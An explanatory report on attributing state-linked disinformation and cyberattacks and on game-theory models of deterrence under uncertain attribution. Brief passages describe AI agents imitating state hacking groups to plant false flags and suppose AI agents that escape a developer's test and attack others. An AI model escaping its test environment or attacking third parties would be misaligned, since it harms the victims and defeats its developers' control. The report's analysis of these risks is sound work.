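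Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or program attaches a signed provenance record to a picture or video, stating which tool made it and how it was edited. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many platforms remove it. A missing record is very weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures don't have one either.

Even if both methods worked perfectly, they would identify only the tool. Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators have all used ChatGPT, as have many ordinary people. The company that runs the tool might be able to find the same text in its logs and identify the account, as OpenAI did with the Rybar tweets, but the account may belong to a middleman.

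### An official's paperwork

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The report mentioned a hashtag in slightly unnatural Japanese meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes that followed the plan. Two unconnected groups are unlikely to have invented such an odd phrase in the same month. In November a more idiomatic version appeared, and one YouTube channel used both versions, so the operators had apparently corrected their Japanese.

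The user also described a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published dissidents' personal details. OpenAI had found a site with that name in 2024 and connected it to Spamouflage, an operation that Meta attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI linked the ChatGPT account to a person also associated with Chinese law enforcement, which is unusually close to identifying a sponsor.

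The status reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. OpenAI could confirm only some of the claims. An official reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate, so the unflattering figures are probably the most reliable. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. None of the anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views.

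The logs mainly covered the paperwork. The memes don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models, and the user claimed that the teams ran open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. OpenAI learned this much about the operation because one person used an American chatbot to tidy up reports. OpenAI banned the account, which presumably made little difference to the hundreds of other operators.

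### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an outsider who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. About 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people promoting him. The documents suggested that a state was involved and noted that Russia had targeted Romania, but contained no proof that Russia had run the accounts. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

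Later that month the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money behind one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The intelligence documents had compared this campaign to a Russian one in Ukraine. The TikTok campaign's influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The party said it had paid for a neutral campaign and had not meant to help him.

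Payment records are usually among the best evidence of a sponsor, but here they led to a domestic party that probably had not intended the result. This weakens one argument for Russian involvement but does not rule it out, because someone else could have organised the comments, and the party's money explains only part of the TikTok activity.

Two years later the government has still not published a full account. Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, said on 27 November 2026 that the election was annulled because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). Six days later he said that Georgescu had had connections with Russia and that a forthcoming report would describe them (Ionescu and Dinu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). According to 24 Канал's *Російський слід у виборах Румунії* (2026), Dan also said that Russia had run a disinformation campaign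 and that Georgescu had benefited from it.

Dan's statements are compatible. The court had objected to undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI, and it could do so without deciding who was behind them. Cancelling the vote was in effect deterrence by denial, since whoever ran the campaign lost the benefit. It also did great harm, because it threw out the votes of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) reports that, without a convincing explanation based on clear evidence, each political camp has settled on its own.

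### Storm-1516 after the sanctions

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that copies the websites and logos of real news organisations to spread invented stories. Researchers at Clemson University first spotted it and have monitored it since late 2023. In August 2026, X accounts already linked to the operation started or helped spread four falsehoods about the Baltic states, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). The accounts and the cloned websites are good evidence that this was the same operation, but the link to a sponsor, Russia's GRU, comes from earlier attributions.

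Much stronger evidence appeared in November, when hackers published data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy living in Russia. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”*, reports that a Russian think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed Dougan's work. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, identifies one of its deputy directors, Yuri Khoroshenky (also known as Khoroshevsky), as an undercover officer of the GRU's Unit 29155. In May 2022 Khoroshenky asked Dougan to post two links promoting a conspiracy theory about American laboratories, and Dougan did so immediately. During 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for Dougan's fake websites.

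This evidence connects the websites to an operator and the operator to a state agency. Its main weakness is that the payment records predate most of the operation's known election campaigns. Hackers can also mix forgeries into genuine files. However, two newsrooms examined this archive, and it fits what the *Washington Post* had reported about Dougan and the GRU in October 2024.

Governments had acted before the leak. The European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025 because, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), he received Russian support and instructions for influencing elections. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador the same month over interference in its federal election. Storm-1516 nevertheless tried to stir tension before two German state elections in 2026, and by the end of July it was targeting the Baltic states.

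Other Russian operations continued. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* describes at least 20 fabricated videos and news reports that Matryoshka produced to divide eastern and western Germans before state elections. Matryoshka and Storm-1516 also attacked likely candidates for the French presidency in 2027, with limited reach. In August 2026, New Zealand announced sanctions on people and organisations involved in Russian influence operations. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of news organisations rose 850% in a year, though part of the increase may come from researchers looking harder.

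The sanctions may still have had some effect, since the operations might have grown faster without them. But Dougan's messages suggest why a penalty might not deter somebody like him. He lived in Moscow and, by Lyndell's account, earned almost nothing from this work, so a freeze on his European assets would cost him little. When the *Washington Post* exposed his work with the GRU, he was furious with the friend he suspected of leaking the information, but he also sent the article to all his friends and wrote that he loved the photograph.

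## What does game theory say about deterrence when the culprit is uncertain?

The EU's sanctions probably did Dougan very little harm. Similarly, a government that expects other countries to blame and punish it whatever it does may have little more to lose from another attack. The simple condition for deterrence, that the expected harm from a response must exceed the gain from attacking, is therefore enough only if a government that holds back will not be punished.

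A better condition compares the two choices. A threat deters when

$$\left(p_{\text{attack}} - p_{\text{restraint}}\right) \times C > G$$

where $p_{\text{attack}}$ is the government's chance of punishment if it attacks, $p_{\text{restraint}}$ is its chance of punishment if it doesn't, *C* is the cost of the punishment and *G* is the gain from attacking.

Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 if punished. The victim punishes it 50% of the time if it attacks and wrongly punishes it 5% of the time if it doesn't. Attacking therefore raises its expected punishment by 0.45 × 40 = 18, which is more than the gain of 10, so the threat deters it. Now suppose the government's reputation is so bad that it would be punished 30% of the time even if it did nothing. Attacking then adds only 0.20 × 40 = 8, so the government does better by attacking, although the chance of punishment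 after an attack is still 50%. In this formula, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as sparing the guilty does. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports that the standard economic theory of crime predicts the same.

The effect of the 30% risk on deterrence depends on where it comes from. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about the act, where nothing happened, from mistakes about identity, where somebody else did it. A person who commits a crime can still be convicted of another person's crime as well. If our government's 30% risk comes entirely from other countries' attacks, it faces that risk whether or not it attacks, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. Attacking then adds the full 50 points, or 20 in expected loss, and the threat deters. If the victim would punish it only once, however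 many attacks it was blamed for, the chance of punishment after attacking is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%. Attacking then adds 35 points, or 14 in expected loss, which is still enough to deter.

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) replied in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that wrongful convictions leave deterrence unharmed only in very limited circumstances. All of this work concerns courts and individual offenders. The lesson for governments is that a false alarm damages deterrence more than a real attack blamed on the wrong country, at least in its effect on the accused country's incentives. The effect on other countries' incentives is a separate problem.

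### One defender and several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) puts the refined condition into a game with one defender and any number of potential attackers. Chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to attack. That player decides whether to attack, knowing how much it would gain, while the others know only how likely various gains are. The defender then receives a signal representing all its evidence, such as the servers, the code and the choice of target. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. Finally, the defender decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

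The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. In a detection failure, the defender does not notice an attack, as happened to the Iranians with Stuxnet. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database, but the apparent attackers were testers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party for a real attack. In 1998 American investigators first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

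Baliga and colleagues measure costs in units chosen so that retaliation costs an attacker 1 and hitting an innocent party costs the defender 1. The defender also gets some benefit *y* from retaliating, perhaps because it disrupts the attack or builds a reputation. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, it expects to lose 1 − *β* from a possible mistake, so it retaliates when

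$$\beta > 1 - y$$

A defender with a *y* of 0.4 therefore needs to be more than 60% sure. An attacker with an opportunity attacks when its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of retaliation. If *i* is the attacker and *s* a possible signal, it attacks when its gain $x_i$ satisfies

$$x_i > \sum_s \left(\pi_i^s - \pi_0^s\right) r_i^s$$

Here $\pi_i^s$ is the chance of signal *s* if *i* attacks, $\pi_0^s$ is the chance of the same signal if nobody attacks, and $r_i^s$ is the chance that the defender retaliates against *i* after seeing *s*. This is the refined condition summed over every signal the defender might see.

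An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. To find one, each player has to predict how the others will behave. The defender's suspicions depend on how often it expects each suspect to attack.

### Hiding behind the main suspect

The main result is that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too. Suppose the defender has three suspects for a new attack, and their past behaviour suggests a probability of guilt of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The evidence points to B with probability 0.7 if B is guilty and 0.15 if someone else is. For simplicity, this example ignores false alarms. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 0.6.

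Now A attacks two and two-thirds times as often, while B and C attack as often as before. The starting probabilities become 0.8 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C.

| | Before | After A becomes more aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| B attacked and the evidence points to B | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 |
| Somebody else attacked and the evidence points to B | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 |
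| Suspicion of B, given this evidence | 0.21 / 0.315 = 0.67 | 0.105 / 0.2325 = 0.45 |
| Does the defender retaliate against B? | Yes | No |

The defender now spares B, although neither B's behaviour nor the quality of the evidence has changed. With less to fear, B attacks more often. It could raise its rate by about 82% before the same evidence brought suspicion of B back up to 0.6. B's extra attacks would make A and C slightly less suspect than they would otherwise be.

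C was safe from retaliation all along, because with the same error rates, evidence pointing to C would have raised suspicion of C only to 0.34 at the start. If C had anything to gain from attacking, it would attack more until the defender began to treat it as a serious suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that, when the evidence is equally good for every suspect, this narrows the gap between aggressive and timid attackers. The defender cannot safely ignore the timid ones. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

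The American cyber strategy of 2018 concentrated on Russia and China. Baliga and colleagues would instead concentrate on whichever adversaries are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to trace or because a slightly higher risk would change their minds. These adversaries are not necessarily the most aggressive.

The process does not keep escalating, because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to each other. There is only one equilibrium, whereas in models of crime waves each extra crime stretches the police further, so the same town could settle at either a low or a high crime rate. If there were two equilibria here, the attacker whose rate rose by the largest proportion from the first to the second would be more suspect in the second. It would face more retaliation and so want to attack less, which contradicts the assumption that its rate rose.

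An attacker can also hide behind a false flag. When the model is extended so that one attacker can imitate the others, that attacker tends to imitate aggressive suspects whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. If North Korea usually leaves clear traces, those traces are strong evidence against it, so another attacker can use them as a disguise. AI may make such disguises easier to create. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could copy the habits of five state-linked groups well enough that analysts could plausibly mistake them for the real ones.

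Baliga and colleagues cite Russia's imitation of North Korean hackers when it attacked the 2018 Olympics as an example of their mechanism. The case fits the theory but does not test it, since Russia might well have attacked the Games even if North Korea had never hacked anybody.

### When better attribution backfires

It seems obvious that a defender with better evidence should deter more attacks. In the model this depends on what improves.

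| Change in the evidence | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never increases them | Each alarm is better evidence, and restraint is safer |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is clear | Never increases them | More retaliation, no extra mistakes |
| Detecting more attacks, with identification equally good for all of them | Never increases them | Has the same effect as cutting false alarms |
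| No longer noticing attacks that are too ambiguous to punish | Never increases them | They stop confusing the evidence about others |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is unclear | Can increase them | They make other evidence less convincing |
| Conclusive proof of some attacks | Can increase them | Attacks without the proof look less suspicious |

A defender could gain by detecting fewer intrusions. If the United States cannot tell Iraqi hackers from teenagers, the teenagers' intrusions make it hesitate to punish Iraq. If it never detected the teenagers, an intrusion it did detect would be stronger evidence against Iraq.

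The trouble with conclusive proof is easiest to see with a single suspect. Suppose the United States sees an alarm 75% of the time when North Korea attacks and 25% of the time when it doesn't. The alarm shows only that traffic came from a North Korean server. The United States retaliates if it is at least 50% sure, and North Korea's gain from attacking is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. If it attacked less often, the United States would dismiss the alarms as false, so attacking would be safe. If it attacked more often, the United States would retaliate after every alarm, so attacking would not be worthwhile.

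American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in 25% of attacks, which gives them conclusive proof, and another 50% of attacks produce only an ordinary alarm. An ordinary alarm is now weaker evidence of an attack, because some real attacks would have revealed the snippet. North Korea can therefore attack a third of the time before an ordinary alarm makes the United States 50% sure that it attacked. The United States retaliates every time it finds the snippet, but its chance of retaliating after an ordinary alarm falls from two-thirds to one-third. With these numbers, the discovery leaves the United States worse off if an attack harms it more than half as much as punishing an innocent country would.

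In another example from the paper, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. Iran must be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. The table shows what happens if each country adjusts in turn.

| | Israel's guilt, if the evidence points to Israel | Saudi guilt, if the evidence points to Saudi Arabia |
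|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 76% | 100% |
| After it, with the same behaviour | 76% | 38% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity | 62% | 56% |
| Both attack at every opportunity | 67% | 50% |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Afterwards, both attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates. AI agents could have a similar effect if they are noisy enough for victims to notice more attacks but leave traces that many groups share.

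These examples rely on chosen numbers, so they prove that better evidence can backfire, not that it usually does. They also assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement kept secret from attackers can't deter them or backfire in this way.

### Deciding in advance

Retaliation cannot prevent an attack that has already happened. A defender that waits until then to decide will retaliate only if it is worthwhile at that point, which is less often than it would have wanted to promise. It could instead commit beforehand, for instance by publishing a doctrine or authorizing military commanders to respond. Baliga and colleagues show that the best commitment never increases any attacker's rate of attack. It usually means retaliating more after strong evidence, but it can mean retaliating less after weak evidence.

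Their example has one attacker, who gets an opportunity half the time, and these chances of each signal:

| | No alarm | Ambiguous alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is an attack | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| If there is no attack | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

An ambiguous alarm is equally likely whether or not the suspect attacked, so punishing the suspect after one does nothing to deter an attack. Without a commitment, the defender still retaliates after about half of ambiguous alarms, because the attacker uses every opportunity and the suspect is quite likely to be guilty. With the best commitment, the defender ignores ambiguous alarms and retaliates after 75% of strong ones, up from 50%. The chance of an attack in any period falls from 50% to 25%.

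Successful deterrence makes the promise harder to keep because attacks become rarer. The suspect is now guilty after only 50% of strong alarms, down from 75%, so the defender must sometimes retaliate when it would rather not. Wrongful retaliation still falls overall, from 12.5% of periods to about 9%, because the defender no longer acts on ambiguous alarms.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommend much the same policy in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which is to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't. Baliga complained to Kellogg Insight that policymakers want to be "super macho" and promise overwhelming force after any sign of an attack. The three also criticise a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's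 location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack, so this policy would punish many innocent governments and give attackers a reason to route their traffic through a rival's country.

A defender may also want to rule out some mild responses in advance. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options never weakens deterrence, but adding a less destructive one can. A defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon in cases where it would have used the stronger one, and attackers will expect this. The result is a reason to worry about relying on token sanctions. It is a poor argument for threatening hackers with nuclear weapons, because it leaves out escalation and, as Baliga and colleagues acknowledge, the danger of making nuclear threats seem normal.

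If several allies must agree on a response, their voting rule also affects deterrence. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) looks for the best rule for a coalition. In an invented example, each of three allies independently votes to retaliate 80% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 20% if it is innocent.

| Votes needed | Retaliation if guilty | Retaliation if innocent | Difference |
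|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 49% | 50 points |
| Two | 90% | 10% | 79 points |
| Three | 51% | 1% | 50 points |

Deterrence depends on how much more likely a potential attacker is to be punished if it attacks than if it doesn't. If allies judge guilt independently, a majority vote makes this difference largest. Requiring unanimity deters no better than letting any one ally trigger punishment, although it is far less likely to punish the innocent. Real allies share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain less from voting.

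### Claiming to be strong

A government can try to strengthen deterrence by saying how hard it could hit back. It can't easily prove this in cyberspace, since many cyber weapons rely on an undiscovered flaw, and demonstrating the weapon allows the target to fix the flaw. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, asked whether claims that a government can make freely and nobody can check could still deter. Their game has one attacker and one defender. The defender knows whether its ability to retaliate is high or low and claims one or the other. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack, then the defender sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to respond.

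In equilibrium, the defender cannot always tell the truth. If attackers believed every claim, a weak defender would often gain by claiming to be strong, and in some cases a strong one would gain by seeming weak. The defender also cannot deter every attack. If nobody ever attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as false and never retaliate, which would give attackers a reason to attack.

A defender's claims of strength can still deter some attacks if they are partly honest. The working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), gives a numerical example in which the defender is strong 40% of the time. A strong defender always claims strength, and a weak one does so about 44% of the time. This lowers the overall chance of an attack from 77.2% to 71.5%.

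By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks about 87% of the time after the defender claims to be strong and 41% of the time after it admits to being weak. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whether or not the evidence shows an attack, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back. Restraint becomes worthwhile after an admission of weakness, because the defender then retaliates only when the evidence points to an attack. On these numbers, a weak defender that retaliates selectively deters better than a probably strong one that retaliates regardless of the evidence.

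In a second example, the defender benefits from claims that *raise* the chance of an attack, from 26.0% to 72.9%. Its average payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249, where an unpunished attack counts as −1. The defender retaliates by mistake less often, because more of the alarms are real, and more of the attacks come when it is strong. However, the example assumes that correct retaliation offsets 90% of the harm from an attack when the defender is strong and 70% when it is weak. Retaliation does not bring back stolen files or undo a blackout, so the example is a weak reason to welcome attacks. The fall in attacks in the first example is more useful, though small.

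### Suspects who are not on the list

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that both of these models take the list of players as known. So does an earlier game of blame and retaliation by Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. This simplification was reasonable when few organisations could carry out a serious attack, but it is less so now that a small group can run a capable AI agent.

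In the worked example, suppose that attackers unknown to the defender start to carry out some of the attacks, and that the evidence wrongly points to B 15% of the time in these cases too. Once they account for more than about 19% of attacks, evidence pointing to B no longer raises suspicion above 0.6, even with A at its original rate. The unknown attackers give B the same cover that A did. The defender can treat them as a source of false alarms, since none of its listed suspects is guilty when they attack, and in the model more false alarms weaken deterrence. The result about hiding therefore still holds, but the defender can't threaten attackers it can't name.

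Attribution can be reliable even with a long list of suspects. If all suspects are equally likely and mistakes are spread evenly among the innocent ones, evidence that picks out the right suspect 70% of the time makes the named suspect 70% likely to be guilty, whether there are three suspects or 21. The defender does worse when mistakes fall mostly on a few notorious names, as they would if attackers imitated those names. If imitation doubled the chance of wrongly pointing to B from 0.15 to 0.30, suspicion of B in the original example would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. To make that adjustment, the defender would have to know that the error rate had doubled, and new tools have no track record from which to estimate it.

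Dam studies a related problem in which an agent has located a neighbour and must strike it, cooperate with it or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. One of these options may be best if no unseen party acts. Dam proves that this option is guaranteed to stay best on average, whatever the agent believes about the unseen parties, only if the chance that one of them acts is below some threshold. The threshold is always under one half if nothing limits what the unseen parties might do. For striking a known aggressor, the threshold is 44.5% in an example where the agent looks two steps ahead and 3.9% in one where it looks 200 steps ahead.

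Above the threshold, striking might still be right, but the agent needs some idea of what the unseen parties would do. Dam's agent also cares only about survival and knows whom it would be striking, so the numbers don't apply to cyberattacks. But in cyberattacks too, even correctly aimed retaliation may provoke a party the defender has not noticed, or expose the defender to one.

### Accidents and repeated attacks

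In both models, attackers know that they are attacking. A developer whose AI agents have escaped from a test may not know that it is attacking, in which case it can't weigh the gain against the risk. In the first model, it resembles an attacker that strikes at a fixed rate whatever the punishment, though the threat of retaliation may still encourage developers to take precautions. Frequent accidents would also help deliberate attackers hide.

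A guilty government can claim that an AI agent escaped from a test as easily as an innocent government can, so the victim has little reason to believe this excuse unless it can check the agent's logs. Unverifiable claims of strength are unconvincing for much the same reason.

The models also treat each attack as a single decision. Baliga and colleagues show that their model also applies to a long series of opportunities, as long as they arise one at a time and nobody changes strategy because of what happened earlier. It can cover simultaneous attacks too, if the costs simply add up and the evidence from each attack is independent. AI agents can easily attack 30 organisations at once, but the traces they leave are unlikely to be independent.

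Independent evidence would greatly help the defender. In the worked example, after A has become more aggressive, one piece of evidence against B leaves suspicion of B at 0.45. If there were two attacks and B was responsible for both or neither, a second, independent piece of evidence from the other attack would raise suspicion to 0.79, and the defender would retaliate. But if both attacks used the same open-source framework or the same false flag, the second piece might only repeat the first, in which case suspicion should stay at 0.45.

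Repetition also allows conflicts to spread, which neither model includes. Baliga and colleagues imagine a world where any player can attack any other. B attacks A, but A blames C and retaliates against it. If C can tell that A struck it, C may strike back, and the fighting spreads. If C can't tell, it may do nothing, so poor attribution might sometimes stop a conflict from growing. That depends on C waiting for evidence, and a frightened government might guess instead.

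## Can deterrence by punishment survive uncertain attribution?

In theory, a threat can deter even when the evidence is imperfect, as long as attacking makes punishment much more likely than not attacking does. Specialists disagree about whether AI will undermine that condition. Some expect attacks that nobody can trace. Others think any attack serious enough to justify retaliation will reveal who was behind it. A third group thinks governments can already identify most attackers but don't punish them enough.

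### Attacks that may leave no trail

Generous and colleagues start from nuclear weapons, where launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics mean that an attacker can't expect to get away with it. They fear that AI will lead to weapons that lack comparable means of tracing the attacker. One of their examples is a biological weapon that does harm only after a long delay.

A long delay would spoil several kinds of evidence. Suppose somebody releases an engineered virus in an airport and the first passengers fall ill four weeks later. By then the airport may have deleted its camera footage, and travellers may have carried the virus to dozens of countries. Doctors may mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Geneticists could compare the virus with known strains, but a match might not identify the attacker. In the anthrax case, more than 100 people had access to the matching flask. If AI had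 designed the virus from scratch, there might be no matching strain in any laboratory.

If an attack with the virus has the same gain of 10 and penalty of 100 as the invented missile case, with a 50% chance that anybody recognises it as an attack, a 30% chance of tracing it and a 50% chance of a response, the attacker's expected penalty is 7.5. This is less than the gain, so the threat fails.

A contagious virus might spread back and kill the attacker's own people. That risk should restrain most governments, whether or not anybody could trace the attack to them. Neither that risk nor the threat of retaliation would restrain a sect that wanted to kill everyone.

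Generous and colleagues discuss a possibility. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that might undermine American military superiority, though they added that a country with one would keep it secret. The think tank CNAS (2026) raises a more immediate concern. It expects the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be harder to detect than the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic caught because the attackers used its platform. It adds that the American government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities. That gap is real, but it mostly makes it harder to identify the AI system used. Investigators can still identify a hacker without knowing which model helped him, provided he made a mistake somewhere else.

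### Large attacks and attackers with demands

The optimists' case rests partly on Lindsay's argument that a damaging attack takes more preparation and so leaves more clues, and partly on motive and timing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which a bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives played the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In the scenario, China has effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence has detected preparations for a cyberattack. If an American port then lost power, everybody would suspect Beijing before the forensic work had begun.

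With suspicion of China that strong, a third country, or a criminal group hoping to profit from the panic, could attack during the crisis and expect China to get the blame, much as B hid behind A in the game-theory example.

The optimists also assume that few parties could carry out a large attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks. They found that the AI available in April 2026 put offensive capabilities within reach of far more people than the language models of 2025 had, including people without expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants had generally struggled even with AI's help and had almost never completed the harder challenges. Crippling a defended power grid is still harder than completing such tasks. But the number of suspects with enough skill is growing, while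 the number with a motive changes much less, so the optimists will probably have to rely more on motive to identify attackers.

The optimists' other argument is that attackers who want concessions have to identify themselves. If a government blacks out a city to force its enemy out of a disputed territory, the enemy has to know whose demand to meet. This argument is sound, but it applies only to coercion. An attacker who steals files, or sabotages centrifuges as Stuxnet did, can succeed without the victim knowing anything.

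Even a coercive attacker may be able to let the victim know who was responsible while keeping everybody else in doubt. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue that anger explains why victims of unclaimed attacks often feel sure who was responsible while other countries with the same information don't. They say anger makes people more certain, keener to blame somebody and less careful with evidence. They tested this in December 2019 on 402 people, who read about an imaginary terrorist attack, and the results supported their explanation. The effect on a government may be smaller, because officials have intelligence reports and weeks to think.

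Iran has used this kind of half-hidden identity. Handala-Hack and the other websites that the Justice Department linked to the country's intelligence ministry also called for the killing of journalists and dissidents. An email account in the Handala name sent death threats to Iranian dissidents and journalists living in the United States. The threats were more frightening if recipients believed Iran was behind them, but the Iranian government never had to claim responsibility.

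A victim who feels certain about who attacked is more likely to retaliate, which should discourage would-be attackers. But that certainty comes partly from anger, and it weakens deterrence if it leads the victim to blame the wrong party. Allies who don't share the anger will want more proof before they join sanctions.

### Is political will the missing part?

Siebens and Pytlak (2025) argue that deterring cyberattacks depends primarily on political resolve. Microsoft paid for their report, *Beyond Denial*, which they wrote for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The company would benefit if governments did more to punish the people who attack its customers, but the argument is still serious.

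Siebens and Pytlak give several reasons why governments hold back. Most governments spy, so they avoid setting penalties for spying that others could turn on them. Punishment can also do damage, for example to trade or to negotiations on other matters, and officials often decide that punishing one more theft isn't worth it. In Southeast Asia, governments often prefer a quiet conversation to a public accusation. And many governments refuse to say which attacks would bring retaliation, hoping that uncertainty will make attackers cautious. Siebens and Pytlak think it makes attackers bolder, because they keep probing until somebody reacts.

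In the invented intrusion case from the first section, a guaranteed response was not enough to deter the attacker because the penalty of 20 was too small. If the response is guaranteed, any penalty above 25 would deter, even though the victim still traces only half of the attacks it notices. In this example, a government determined enough to always respond and to impose a harsher penalty could deter the attack without better forensics.

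Real governments can't increase their resolve independently of the evidence, because doubt about the culprit is one reason they hesitate. Siebens and Pytlak accept that deterrence becomes almost impossible if nobody can determine who was responsible. Their argument is strongest where the evidence is already good and the government still does little, as with some of the thefts by Chinese contractors.

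They also report that severe cyberattacks are becoming rarer and minor ones more common, and suggest that attackers may expect consequences for the severe ones. That is possible, but severe attacks are also harder to carry out, and most governments have no reason to attempt one in peacetime. The trend alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What happened after governments named hackers

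Since 2015, the United States has imposed sanctions on hundreds of people and organisations over cyberattacks. Siebens and Pytlak find that the countries named in public accusations don't appear to have cut back much on cyberattacks, and they want more research on whether sanctions work. The table gives four well-known cases.

| Who | Penalty | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese army officers | Indictment, May 2014 | Fewer visible Chinese intrusions for about two years |
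| Russian intelligence agencies, including the GRU | Sanctions and 35 expulsions, December 2016 | The GRU's NotPetya attack, six months later |
| Russia's foreign intelligence service, over SolarWinds | Sanctions and ten expulsions, April 2021 | New intrusions by the same group from May |
| Behzad Mesri, an Iranian hacker | Sanctions, 2018 and 2019 | Joint leader of a hacking group by summer 2023 |

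The Chinese case is the most encouraging. In June 2016 the security company FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government, and found that their intrusions had declined markedly since the middle of 2014. The decline began soon after the indictment and more than a year before September 2015, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets for its companies. But Xi was also reorganising the army and concentrating power in his own hands, which FireEye thought had contributed to the decline. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

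Comparing the number of intrusions detected before and after a penalty may not show whether the penalty deterred a group. When a government names a group, it often publishes the group's tools. Defenders then look for those tools and find more intrusions, so the count can rise even if the group is less active. The count can also fall without any drop in activity if the group switches to new tools. A good study would follow many groups, some named and some not, and would need a way to detect their intrusions that didn't depend on the published tools.

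The four cases are also a poor sample, because anyone who gave up hacking after an indictment would not have made the news again. But this doesn't easily explain NotPetya. Six months after the expulsions, an agency that the United States had just punished caused billions of dollars of damage, which suggests that it thought the next penalty would be bearable too.

### The August 2026 sanctions

On 18 August 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company they accuse of stealing research and other data from hundreds of victims, including universities and companies. Nine of the 17 had faced charges since March 2018, apparently without being brought to court (Al-Monitor, 2026). The new charges don't prove that the nine kept hacking, because the new indictment replaces an older one and may cover some of the same acts.

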